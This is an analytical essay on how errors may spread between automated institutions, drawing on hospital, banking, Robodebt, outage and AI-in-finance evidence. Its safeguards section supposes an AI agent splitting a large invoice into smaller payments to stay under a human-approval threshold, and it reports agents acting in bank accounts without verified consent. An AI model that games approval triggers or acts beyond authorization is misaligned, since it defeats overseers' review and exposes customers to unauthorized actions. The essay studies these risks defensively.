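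The 92.5 percent limit is relative to each department's occupancy on its busiest night, which the researchers counted as full. They used this measure because hospital managers told them that the number of certified beds could differ a lot from the number with staff and equipment. A hospital that applied the limit to its certified beds could pass the turning point while its reported occupancy was still below 92.5 percent.

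If harm starts only above a threshold, a little spare capacity in the right place can prevent much of it. By the model's estimate, 1 percent more capacity would have reduced the number of patients above the turning point by 16 percent and avoided 21 of the 78 deaths. With full staffing, the added capacity would have cost about 30 million euros a year, or 1.37 million for each life saved. Adding the beds but calling in staff only on crowded days would have cost 43 percent less. Letting nearby hospitals share patients would have avoided about a third of the deaths without any new beds. These are calculations from the fitted model, and no hospital had tried the changes.

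Medical Xpress' *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality, finds analysis* (2023) reports a similar link between occupancy and deaths in 102 Swiss general hospitals, with smaller hospitals reaching their limit at much lower occupancy. Chance would produce some of that difference. If patients arrive independently, the number of patients in a hospital that averages 20 will typically vary by four or five (22 percent), while in one that averages 200 it will vary by about 14 (7 percent). The small hospital therefore needs proportionally more empty beds for the same protection.

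This is fairly good evidence that operating with little slack can do no visible harm for a long time and then become deadly. It isn't evidence of a cascade, because the wards kept working and the German study did not examine effects on other institutions.

### Disasters at suppliers

Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, followed failures from one firm to another. They used 41 major natural disasters in the United States between 1978 and 2013, mostly hurricanes but also blizzards, floods and earthquakes. They identified supply links because listed US companies have to name any customer that accounts for more than a tenth of their sales. Their sample included 2,051 customer firms.

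When a disaster struck the county where a supplier had its headquarters, the customer's sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, compared with an average of about 10 percent. That is a large drop, given that these suppliers accounted for only about 2.5 percent of their customers' costs. For every dollar of sales that suppliers lost, customers lost \$2.40. Customers did not make up the lost sales later. Losses also spread to the customers' other suppliers, which the disaster had not hit.

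A storm could hurt both firms directly, which would be common exposure instead of contagion. Barrot and Sauvagnat therefore left out pairs of firms within 300 miles of each other. They also checked pairs that had traded in other years but were not trading when the disaster struck, and found no effect. Because the firms did not cause the disasters, this is some of the best available evidence that failures spread along links between institutions.

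Customers' sales fell significantly only when the supplier made something hard to replace, which the researchers judged by the type of product, the supplier's research spending and its patents. This fits the model of Elliott and colleagues, in which production can collapse only if firms need several inputs made to their own specifications. But a fall of 3 percentage points in sales growth is much smaller than the collapse in that model.

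The study did not measure inventories, so it shows the cost of lacking a substitute but not the cost of holding too little stock. Customers' sales fell a few quarters after the disaster, later than the suppliers' own sales. Stocks of parts may have covered the first few months, although long delivery times could produce the same delay.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Bank regulation offers an unusually clear test of whether optimization can hollow out a measured buffer. A bank's capital is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. From 2007, the Basel II rules let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital each loan required. The main input was the probability of default, the chance that the borrower would fail to repay within the next year. Lower estimates reduced the amount of capital a bank had to hold.

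Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied Germany, where 45 of 1,603 banks adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's capital requirements depended on its own estimates for some loans but not for others. Many firms also borrowed from more than one bank. The researchers could therefore take a single firm in a single year and compare two banks' estimates of what should have been the same number, one that affected the bank's capital and one that did not.

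The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that did not. For a typical borrower, that reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. Later defaults showed that the banks had underestimated defaults on the loans where the estimate affected capital, with no such bias on the others. In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The median estimate in the later version was only 0.38 percent.

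If the rules had used actual default rates, these loans would have required 34.7 billion euros more capital, an increase of 76 percent. The banks could therefore meet the requirement in full with about 57 percent of the capital they would have needed under actual default rates.

When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate did not change significantly, which suggests that nobody simply typed in lower numbers. The gap appeared among new loans. By 2010, estimates for loans from the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about 1 percentage point more than estimates for loans from the year before. One plausible explanation is that once a good score reduced the capital a bank had to hold, banks had a reason to lend to firms whose weaknesses the model missed. Behn and colleagues compare the result to Goodhart's law and say that their paper isn't about outright fraud.

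The banks seem to have known about risk that their models' estimates left out, since they charged similar or higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates. Underestimation was also worst where banks had the most to gain from it, among those short of capital and on loans where a small change in the estimate saved the most. It persisted in every year to the end of the data in 2012, through a recession and a recovery, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

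Supervisors had examined every model before approving it, and the banks had to validate each one annually, but these checks did not close the gap. Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to those that kept the simpler rules, so banks with thinner buffers gained market share, as the theory of shrinking slack predicts.

The data cover only large loans in one country, though Behn and colleagues cite three papers that confirm the pattern in other settings. The data don't show that any bank failed as a result, or whether the extra lending was worth the added risk. But they do establish that a buffer can become much weaker while every institution complies with the rule. This is the best field evidence for that claim, and it involves human incentives, an external inspector and models with thousands of parameters, much as an AI-run insurer would.

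### Required buffers in the pandemic

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators required banks to hold an extra layer of capital above the minimum. The minimum is 4.5 percent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, and the basic buffer adds 2.5 percent. Banks are supposed to use the buffer in bad times to absorb losses and keep lending. A bank that uses it faces limits on dividends and bonuses until it rebuilds the buffer.

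In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, supervisors encouraged banks to draw on their buffers, but hardly any did. The Basel Committee's *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms* (2021) reports that only two of 232 banks were within their buffers at any point in the first half of the year, and one of those had been there before the pandemic. About a third of the supervisors who answered a survey said that banks had indicated they were reluctant to use their buffers.

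The count of two banks is weaker evidence than it looks. Most banks entered the pandemic with capital well above the buffer, and governments protected borrowers, so few banks needed to use it. The Basel Committee therefore concluded that the buffers had "not yet been clearly tested". Comparing banks close to the buffer with banks further above it is more informative. If the closer banks lend less, they may be protecting the buffer instead of using it.

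In most of the comparisons, banks with less capital above the buffer cut lending more. The Basel Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022) summarizes one study of 16 US banking groups and about 54,000 firms, in which these banks were 4.6 percentage points more likely to end a lending relationship with a smaller firm. In the euro area, the quarter of banks closest to the buffer cut their lending to businesses by about 3.5 percentage points relative to other banks. Their customers ended up with less credit overall, so other lenders did not make up the difference. But another study of US banks found no relationship, and in the Committee's own new analysis of up to 152 banks, the relationship was no longer significant after adjusting for other features of the banks. The adjustment reduced the sample, and the data came only twice a year, so the analysis could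 have missed a real effect.

Banks may have good reasons to avoid using the buffer. Victoria Saporta, a Bank of England official whom Jones (2021) quotes, said that "there may be stigma associated with use of a regulatory buffer". Investors could take such use as a sign of weakness, and no bank wants to be the first to show it. A bank may also want to save its capital for worse losses later, a prudent motive that is hard to distinguish from fear of stigma.

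Researchers can test whether banks see the buffer as softer than the minimum by studying how banks set their own capital targets, which doesn't require a crisis. If they did, they would raise their targets less when regulators raised the buffer than when regulators raised the minimum. Two studies of large euro area banks, which the Basel Committee summarizes, found that banks responded at least as strongly to the buffer.

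Suppose a bank holds capital of 8.5 percent. It can lose 4 points before reaching the minimum of 4.5, but if it treats the top of the buffer, at 7 percent, as the real minimum, it can use only 1.5 points, and the rest of its capital is there mainly to satisfy the rule. A hospital would have the same problem if its lender required it to hold thirty days of cash at all times, since paying wages out of that cash during an interruption would breach the loan agreement.

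No large international bank failed in the early pandemic, and those with more capital increased their lending by more, although public support makes it hard to say how much the buffers contributed. Even capital that a bank is unwilling to use protects its creditors if losses eventually force the bank to use it. Before the 2008 crisis, many US banks held capital just above the 10 percent threshold at which regulators classed them as well capitalized. By the end of 2009, losses had pushed a substantial number below it, and those banks then restricted their lending for a long time. Their capital absorbed the losses but did not sustain lending to customers, and continued lending is what prevents contagion to other institutions.

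Regulators can also make a buffer usable by lowering the requirement. The Basel Committee found that reductions in capital requirements helped banks keep lending during the pandemic, though the evidence was weaker for the one buffer designed for this purpose. This remedy works only if an authority notices the shock and acts before institutions begin to protect themselves. Regulators could do that over several weeks in 2020, but it would be much harder if errors spread between institutions within hours.

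### Trading halts

A trading halt is a buffer that gives people time to check the news and find buyers when prices fall too far. In January 2016, China introduced a halt for its whole stock market. According to C3S, a 5 percent move in the main index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move would stop it for the rest of the day.

The rule first halted trading on January 4, the day it took effect. The CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) reports that prices had fallen by 5 percent shortly after one o'clock and plunged again as soon as trading resumed. CISI's *Circuit breakers* reports that on January 7 the market was open for only 29 minutes before the halts took effect. The authorities withdrew the rule after four days.

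According to CISI, the halts gave people a reason to sell sooner. An investor who sees the market down 4 percent may fear being stuck with shares during a halt and sell while it is still possible. Many such sales trigger the halt. After the pause, the second threshold is only 2 points away, so investors have even more reason to sell early. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derive the effect from a model of rational investors. In the model, trading surges and volatility rises sharply as prices approach the threshold, and the higher volatility makes a halt more likely. They also report market data that support these predictions. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) examined the two days in China and concluded that the halts failed to stabilize the market, delayed price adjustment and added to volatility.

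*Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior*, by contrast, used intraday data and found no magnet effect between China's two thresholds. Two days of halts are too few to settle the matter, since nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without the rule. They also don't discredit halts in general. The United States sets its first threshold at 7 percent, and MIT Sloan quotes Hui Chen, who worked on the model, asking whether a different design could have prevented what happened in China.

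Traders near a halt and banks near a buffer both know exactly where the line is and expect to lose something by crossing it, so they act before they reach it. If the invented insurer announced that it would freeze all payments once 5 percent of bills looked suspicious, the hospital would have a reason to send in its bills early whenever the figure approached 4 percent. Any halt on AI activity would have to allow for this. A pause also has to be long enough for somebody to learn something. Fifteen minutes may be enough to find a mistyped order, but not to find out whether an economy is slowing.

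### Buffers under AI planning

None of these studies measures whether AI planning has reduced inventories, staffing or reserve capacity, so they can't show that AI is already removing slack. A fall in stock or staff alone would not show it either, because better forecasts can let a smaller buffer cover ordinary variation.

Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses 100 boxes of a drug each week, and its forecast is typically off by 20. It keeps 40 boxes in reserve, twice the typical error. New software halves the error, so the pharmacy halves the reserve to 20 boxes. It runs out no more often than before in ordinary weeks, but if a flood stops deliveries, the reserve now lasts about a day and a half instead of nearly three days.

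The same problem can go unnoticed in staffing. In a common approximation, the average wait in a queue is proportional to the variability of arrivals and review times. If scheduling software halved that variability, the insurer's reviewer could work at 95 percent utilization instead of 90 with almost the same average wait. But catching up after a lost day would take 19 days instead of 9, because it depends on spare time, not on variability.

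A useful study would therefore record how long each institution takes to recover from an interruption, along with its stock and staff. Its design could draw on the German bank reform. Hospital groups and retailers often introduce software one site at a time, so researchers could compare sites that already use it with sites still waiting for it, provided managers did not base the order on how much slack each site had.

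The queueing calculation carries over to AI-run systems because it applies wherever work arrives irregularly, whether a person or a program does it. A company can often rent more computing power within minutes, so software may seldom be the bottleneck, but it is harder to add people to review the outputs. An insurer that automates everything except the final review could overwhelm its reviewers. The hospital threshold carries over less easily because it arose partly from staff being tired and frightened. Software would have different limits, perhaps including a setting that approves any bill still waiting after a fixed time.

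The supplier study is a good guide to what happens when an AI service stops working and its customers can't quickly replace it. Like the model of Elliott and colleagues, it is a poorer guide to wrong outputs, which customers may not notice. Each disaster in the study hit a limited area, whereas an outage at a widely used model supplier could affect customers everywhere at once.

The result on bank models probably applies best to automated institutions, because it required only a score that saved money, discretion over what to score, and inspectors who saw less than the bank did. AI systems could search for favourable cases much faster than loan officers could. They could also give inspectors more information, for example by comparing every estimate with the borrower's outcome. That comparison exposed the German banks, but it was possible only after borrowers had defaulted.

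Software can also leave a buffer unspent, for a simpler reason than stigma. If the hospital's payment software has a rule that cash must never fall below thirty days of costs, then when the insurer stops paying, it will delay wages and suppliers' bills and leave the reserve untouched. Someone has to specify beforehand when the software may spend the reserve and how quickly it must rebuild it, then test those instructions by cutting off the insurer's payments in a simulation.

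## Automated institutions in practice

A simulation can test whether a buffer would hold, but only the record of deployed systems can reveal whether errors have actually spread between automated institutions. That record is full of bad numbers and large disruptions, most of which are something other than a cascade. An event is a cascading metric failure only if four things happened:

1. One institution's proxy came apart from its goal.
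2. Other institutions acted on that institution's output.
3. Their own measures then came apart from their own goals as a result.
4. Review came too late to prevent it.

The inflated bills in the invented example meet all four conditions, because the insurer's own measure stays high while the insurer pays for care that never took place, and the auditor arrives months later.

Each condition excludes a different kind of event. A software crash involves no misleading measure. A wrong bill that a family pays out of its savings harms the family, but the family has no measure of its own for the bill to distort. If the insurer would have made the same mistake with accurate bills, the cause is common exposure, not contagion.

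### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised welfare debts using simple division, without machine learning. The welfare agency, Centrelink, pays benefits by the fortnight and reduces them according to what a person earned in that fortnight. Under Robodebt, it took annual income figures from the tax office, spread each one evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported. According to barnoldlaw (2023), if the averaged figure exceeded what the person could earn in a fortnight before losing benefit, Centrelink assumed an overpayment and raised a debt.

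Suppose a benefit pays 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 200. (These rates are invented.) A woman works for half the year at 2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and correctly claims 600 for each of the remaining 13 fortnights. Her annual income is 26,000, which averages 1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would have been entitled to only 200, so averaging produces a debt of $13\times400$, or 5,200 dollars, even though she owes nothing.

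Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. The proxy was therefore least accurate for people who move in and out of work, as many people on benefits do.

Centrelink had used computers to find mismatches for years, and Field notes in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* that the use of algorithms was not new. Previously, staff investigated a mismatch before raising a debt, for example by asking an employer for payroll records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the figure themselves, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Staff had examined about 20,000 mismatches a year, and by late 2016 the automated system was sending about that many letters a week.

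The robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the government raised A\$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. *Accountability and justice*, an earlier report that called for a Royal Commission, puts the number at approximately 433,000, which makes the average debt about A\$4,000. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people, often through private debt collectors, for almost A\$752 million.

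The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme began in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), the commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the income rules in the Social Security Act.

Robodebt clearly meets three of the four conditions. Averaged income diverged from actual income. Other institutions acted on the resulting debts. Collectors pursued people who didn't respond, and the government could take their tax refunds. Review also came far too late. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept calculating debts from averaged income alone for almost three more years, about two-thirds of the scheme's life. In 2020 it zeroed every debt based on averaged income.

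The remaining condition is doubtful. A collector that judged its work by the money it recovered would have seen nothing wrong. That measure suited a collector whose goal was to earn commission, and failed only if the goal was to collect money that people really owed. There is no sign that the collectors' results misled anyone else, such as a lender. Robodebt is better described as one institution's metric failure, whose effects other institutions passed on to the public.

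People had years to act, so it is also a poor example of errors moving too fast to catch. The Commissioner's preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The people in charge ignored the warnings, as in Perrow's reading of the 2008 crisis.

### Two outages

The outages at CrowdStrike and Amazon unfolded much faster. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows computers. On July 19, 2024, it sent customers an update that caused the software to try to read a 21st input value when only 20 existed. The program that checked updates before release was also written for 21 values, so it passed the file, and computers that loaded it crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines went down, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines but enough to disrupt airlines, banks and hospitals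 in many countries.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which was quick by most standards but still too slow, because the company sent this kind of update to all customers at once. Repairs took longer because technicians had to restart many machines by hand, one at a time. By CrowdStrike's count, it took about ten days to get 99 percent of the affected software back online. If the company had first tried the update on 1 percent of customers, the same mistake might have stopped about 85,000 machines.

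The damage also depended on what each customer had in reserve. Most US airlines recovered within a day or two, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because its system for matching crews to flights couldn't catch up.

Amazon's outage, which began late on October 19, 2025, in its largest group of data centres, in Virginia, looks much like one of Perrow's system accidents. According to an account later published by Amazon's engineers, one program regularly wrote new plans for the internet addresses of a widely used database. Three copies of a second program, kept in separate locations for safety, applied those plans. One copy became unusually slow, and while it was still working through an old plan, another copy applied a much newer one and began deleting outdated plans. The slow copy had checked that its plan was current, but that check was out of date by the time it overwrote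 the new plan with the old one. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and left the database with no address.

Each program worked roughly as its designers intended. The spare copies, which were meant to guard against breakdown, made the collision possible. The automation could not repair the blank record, so people had to fix it.

Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the system that manages Amazon's rented servers then got stuck. It had so many lapsed connections to renew that renewals expired before it could finish them, and each expired renewal went back in the queue. These retries kept the queue from clearing, so staff had to hold back new work to let the system recover. Most services took about 14 hours to return to normal.

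Neither outage was a cascading metric failure. Customers didn't go on to make decisions based on a misleading number, even if CrowdStrike's "pass" could loosely be called a proxy for a safe update, as the light at Three Mile Island was a proxy for a closed valve. Customers' screens went blank or their apps stopped loading, and they knew about it within minutes. The outages do show that many institutions share suppliers whose automation can affect all of them faster than anyone can intervene. The same route could deliver a faulty scoring model, with no blank screen to alert customers to the problem.

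### Hospital billing and insurance claims

American hospitals and insurers are the closest real counterpart to the invented ring, and there is good evidence that billing codes drifted before the current generation of AI. Daniel Crespin and colleagues studied hospital discharges in five states for a 2024 article in *Health Affairs*. They found that discharges coded at the highest intensity grew by 41 percent between 2011 and 2019, and would have grown by only 13 percent if hospitals had not changed how they coded.

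Both sides have automated since then. The US health department's technology office reported in 2025 that, among hospitals using predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2024. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners also reported in 2025 that 84 percent of 93 health insurers in 16 states were using AI or machine learning in some form. These figures show adoption, but not how much the software raised the codes, how often one model's output went straight into another, or how many staff still looked at the bills in between.

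Insurers have also resisted higher billing codes. In 2025 Cigna announced that it would pay some claims for complex doctor's visits at one level below the level billed. This should offer some reassurance to pessimists about cascades, because the institution that pays for the error has acted against it.

Cutting all payments by a formula to offset inflated bills can hide the problem, however. Suppose half of all hospitals inflate their bills by 20 percent, so the average bill is 10 percent too high, and the insurer cuts every payment by about 9 percent to compensate. Its total spending is then correct, but the honest hospitals receive 91 dollars for every 100 dollars of care and the others receive 109. If the insurer watched only its total spending, it would see no error, and the honest hospitals would have a strong reason to start inflating their bills.

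The resistance also weakens when the insurer can pass the cost on. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to cover older Americans, and it pays more for members with more serious recorded diagnoses. MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, estimated in March 2025 that differences in coding would add about $40 billion to that year's payments. A diagnosis that makes a patient look sicker can therefore benefit both the doctor's employer and the insurer.

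Of these cases, this one is closest to a documented cascade. A record of diagnoses stops matching patients' health, another institution bases payments on that record, and it then overestimates what the patients will cost. But if the government's risk score only adds up the insurers' diagnoses, I would hesitate to call this a cascade, because it is arguably one faulty measure used in two places. The process is also slow, officials estimate the size of the mismatch every year, and the problem long predates current AI systems.

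Errors in the opposite direction are harder to count. KFF, a health policy research group, reported in January 2025 that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the denials and won at least partly in 81.7 percent of those appeals. If a successful appeal means the denial was wrong and a failed one means it was right, appeals showed that about 10 percent of all denials were wrong and about 2 percent were right. Nobody appealed the other 88 percent, so the true error rate could be almost anywhere from 10 to 98 percent. The appealed denials may not be representative, because people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal.

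| Case | A proxy came apart from its goal | Others acted on it | Their own measures failed | Review came too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Yes, by years |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | No | No | No | Yes, by minutes |
| Amazon, 2025 | No | No | No | Yes, by hours |
| Hospital and insurer coding | Yes, before recent AI | Yes | Arguably, in Medicare Advantage | Officials know, but the gap persists |

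Mortgage securitization before 2008 may well satisfy every column, though mostly through human decisions, and trading algorithms have spread bad prices within minutes.

### How cases come to light

None of these cases is a clear cascade among AI systems, but this is weaker evidence against such cascades than it may seem, because a metric failure can be harder to notice than an outage. When a failure improves every institution's figures, none of them has a reason to investigate, and the people harmed may each lose a little without knowing why. Robodebt became well documented because it sent letters demanding money to people who could tell that the demand was wrong. Even then, a Commission needed 115 witnesses and over 958,000 government documents to establish who had known what.

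Suppose ten cascades had occurred and outsiders had a 5 percent chance of recognizing each one. The probability that they would have recognized none is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent. If they had a 50 percent chance of recognizing each, that probability falls to about 0.1 percent. How much we can infer from the absence of recognized cascades therefore depends almost entirely on the detection rate, which nobody has measured.

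Accounts of automation going wrong rely heavily on a handful of scandals, so they can also exaggerate the danger. They omit most automated benefit payments, claims and credit decisions, which an estimate of how often errors spread would need to include.

### How coupled institutions are now

The best information on how far institutions have handed decisions to AI comes from finance, but most of it describes use within firms rather than links between them. In 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed nearly 120 British financial firms and found that three-quarters already used AI. Of the uses the firms reported, 55 percent involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. The top three suppliers accounted for 44 percent of the model providers that firms named.

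Two years is a long time in this field. The percentages also count uses rather than money, and one autonomous system that approves loans could matter more than fifty that summarize documents.

A fourth survey was due in 2026. In April of that year, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to a parliamentary committee to reject its accusation that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. In the letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden cited evidence that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly".

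In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) described a system likely to become more autonomous. Trading firms, according to the speech, mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research. This was based on a review by practitioners, which is informative about ordinary practice but isn't a count. In shopping and payments, people had mainly used agents for recommendations and still made the purchases themselves, though companies were working to automate purchasing too.

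Automating that step would tighten the coupling. A bank can do this without improving the model, and may only have to remove a confirmation screen.

Some large banks have gone further internally. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, described plans for AI agents to run for hours on their own in 2026. Waldron added that, because of security concerns, agents that run for longer were not ready for corporate use.

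The most specific evidence of agents crossing between institutions came in November 2026 from a speech by Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr said major banks had found agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts. The banks could not verify that the customers had authorized the agents or that the agents' actions matched the customers' instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026) notes that the speech relays reports from banks and gives no count of the accounts affected. The speech still establishes that some of these links between institutions exist and that the bank at one end did not design them.

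Barr's better-known warning was that agents might detect a higher interest rate elsewhere, or a sign that a bank was in trouble, and move many customers' deposits at once. A run could then develop in minutes. This hasn't happened, but runs had already become fast without agents. In March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, about a quarter of its deposits.

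Speed matters less at first than how much money the agents control. If a bank can pay out 20 percent of its deposits immediately and agents control 5 percent, the bank can still pay even if they withdraw everything in a second. If they control 30 percent, it cannot. People may also follow the agents, so the share that agents can safely control is probably lower than 20 percent. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, gives reasons to expect the share to stay small for now, including technical obstacles and most depositors' tendency to leave their money where it is.

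A bank run would also be an awkward case for the four-part test. Suppose the agents react to a false sign of trouble, such as a misread news report. The bank is sound when they start withdrawing money, but the withdrawals cause it to fail. Anyone who later checked the agents' warning against the outcome would score it as correct.

Barr worried that firms trading with a few models trained on overlapping data might react to the same news in the same way, and that a shared flaw or a manipulated input could disrupt markets. Barr also said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, which is consistent with Breeden's account from June.

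Public concern has grown faster than this evidence. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87 percent of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. This figure measures opinion, not coupling, and the respondents pointed to cyberattacks, complicated financing and a fall in AI companies' earnings. A stock market decline after disappointing earnings has little to do with errors passing between automated institutions.

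| Statement | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 2 percent of AI uses in British finance were fully autonomous in 2024 | Survey of firms |
| 87 percent of the Federal Reserve's contacts named AI as a salient risk | Survey of opinion |
| Trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks | Practitioners' review |
| Agents have tried to act in retail bank accounts | Reports from major banks, without a count |
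| Similar agents could amplify market stress | Officials' judgement, with simulations under way |
| Agents could cause a bank run within minutes | Officials' judgement |

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, belongs mostly to the bottom half of this table. In June 2026 it published a draft of 12 practices for firms that adopt AI. In the draft, The Asian Banker reports, the Board warned that dependence on a few suppliers and shared models could push institutions towards the same behaviour and make a downturn worse. The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) quotes the Board's concern that the risks from autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", including disruption to connected systems. Both mechanisms are plausible and match the models of common exposure and contagion. The draft's case studies illustrate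 how firms apply the practices, so a supervisor cannot use them to estimate how likely either mechanism is.

Outside finance, there are even fewer cases to count. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the Gradient Institute's August 2026 report for the Australian government, instead sorts deployments by who can set the rules. One organization may control every agent, several may share an environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure where nobody is in charge. As agents cross more boundaries, the organization that deployed them keeps fewer of the useful controls.

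An insurer's internal claims system is in the first group, and the insurer can switch it off. For an error that travels all the way around the ring of four, the ring is closer to the third group than to the second. Contracts connect its members, as in the second group, but a contract between the hospital and the insurer gives neither of them any say over the lender's model.

### Safeguards under discussion

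Officials have proposed safeguards mainly against outages, attacks and panics, and some of these safeguards would do little about a flawed metric. Breeden asks whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The evidence on past trading halts is mixed. A halt also needs a trigger, such as a plunge in prices, and inflated bills don't provide one.

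A second proposal would let one institution take over another's basic functions during a disruption. Breeden cites Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022. This approach depends on the other institutions having enough spare capacity. In a group of ten equal-sized banks that can each handle 15 percent more customers than usual, if one fails, the other nine have room for $9\times15=135$ percent of a bank's customers, which is enough. If two fail, the remaining eight have room for 120 percent, short of the 200 percent required. With a margin of 10 percent instead of 15, the group could not replace even one bank.

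The arrangement breaks down when several banks fail together, which shared software makes more likely. Breeden also raises the possibility of completely separate fail-over systems, which take over when the main system stops, or a requirement that firms be able to rebuild core systems from bare machines. A backup running the same security software would have crashed alongside the original in July 2024, so the separation has to include software. Protecting against a metric failure requires even more separation, because a backup that calculates the same averaged income from the same tax data will raise the same false debts, even on independent hardware.

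These plans are in tension with the advice on cyber defence. AI tools are finding so many software flaws that Breeden wants firms and their suppliers to install fixes quickly, before attackers exploit them. But the CrowdStrike failure is a reason to release updates slowly and in stages. A supplier can do some of both, perhaps by updating a small random group an hour before everyone else, but this would catch only faults that appear within that hour, such as a crash, and would miss a slight bias in a credit score.

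Regulators have developed human approval further than any other safeguard. In its final guidance, issued in October 2026, the Financial Stability Board recommended that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person (Reuters, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, 2026). The Board also dropped its draft recommendation that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways".

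That warning also applies to the rules that trigger human review. If a bank requires approval for payments above 10,000 dollars, and an agent has learned that smaller payments go through sooner, it may pay a 50,000-dollar invoice in six parts. A limit on the total paid to each recipient would prevent this, but people would have more cases to review.

Volume is the other difficulty. Suppose a bank's agents take 10,000 actions a day and 2 percent of them need approval. At ten minutes each, the reviews take about 33 hours a day, which is enough work for five reviewers. If the agents' activity grows tenfold, the bank needs fifty reviewers or has to cut each review to a minute. These figures support Breeden's view that a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". Review need not be rare, but a rule written for today's volume can lose most of its value as volume grows,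 even if nobody changes the rule.

According to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (2026), Barr called for three safeguards on agents that act in customers' accounts: explicit verification of consent to specific operations, technical limits on what the agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values. Consent checks should be good at stopping impostors, but they would do less to stop a run, because every customer may have genuinely told an agent to keep their money safe.

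Most of this guidance leaves the decision to the firm. The Financial Stability Board (2026) said in June that its practices were not an international standard and that it had not developed them to address the recent risks from frontier models, though some would help. Britain has stronger powers over suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, but by April 2026 the Treasury had not used them to designate any supplier. The parliamentary committee was pressing it to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year.

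Such powers matter because the firm that uses a model may be unable to see its faults. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe a supply chain in which the developer knows a model's weaknesses but not how it will be used, while the user who has that knowledge is unaware of the weaknesses. Some risks arise only when the parts interact, so nobody knows about them beforehand. Reed and colleagues conclude that supervision after the event becomes ineffective for managing risk and that regulators should take a more active role.

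I think this is right for a payment that nobody can reverse, but too strong for errors that build up over months. Australia later cancelled the Robodebt debts, but it lacked an early, independent check of whether they were real. If even one debt in ten had been wrong, a random sample of 50, checked against payslips, would have had a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one false debt. A supervisor could check a similar sample of bills or loans that had passed through several institutions, but would need access to records in all of them, which no single institution has.
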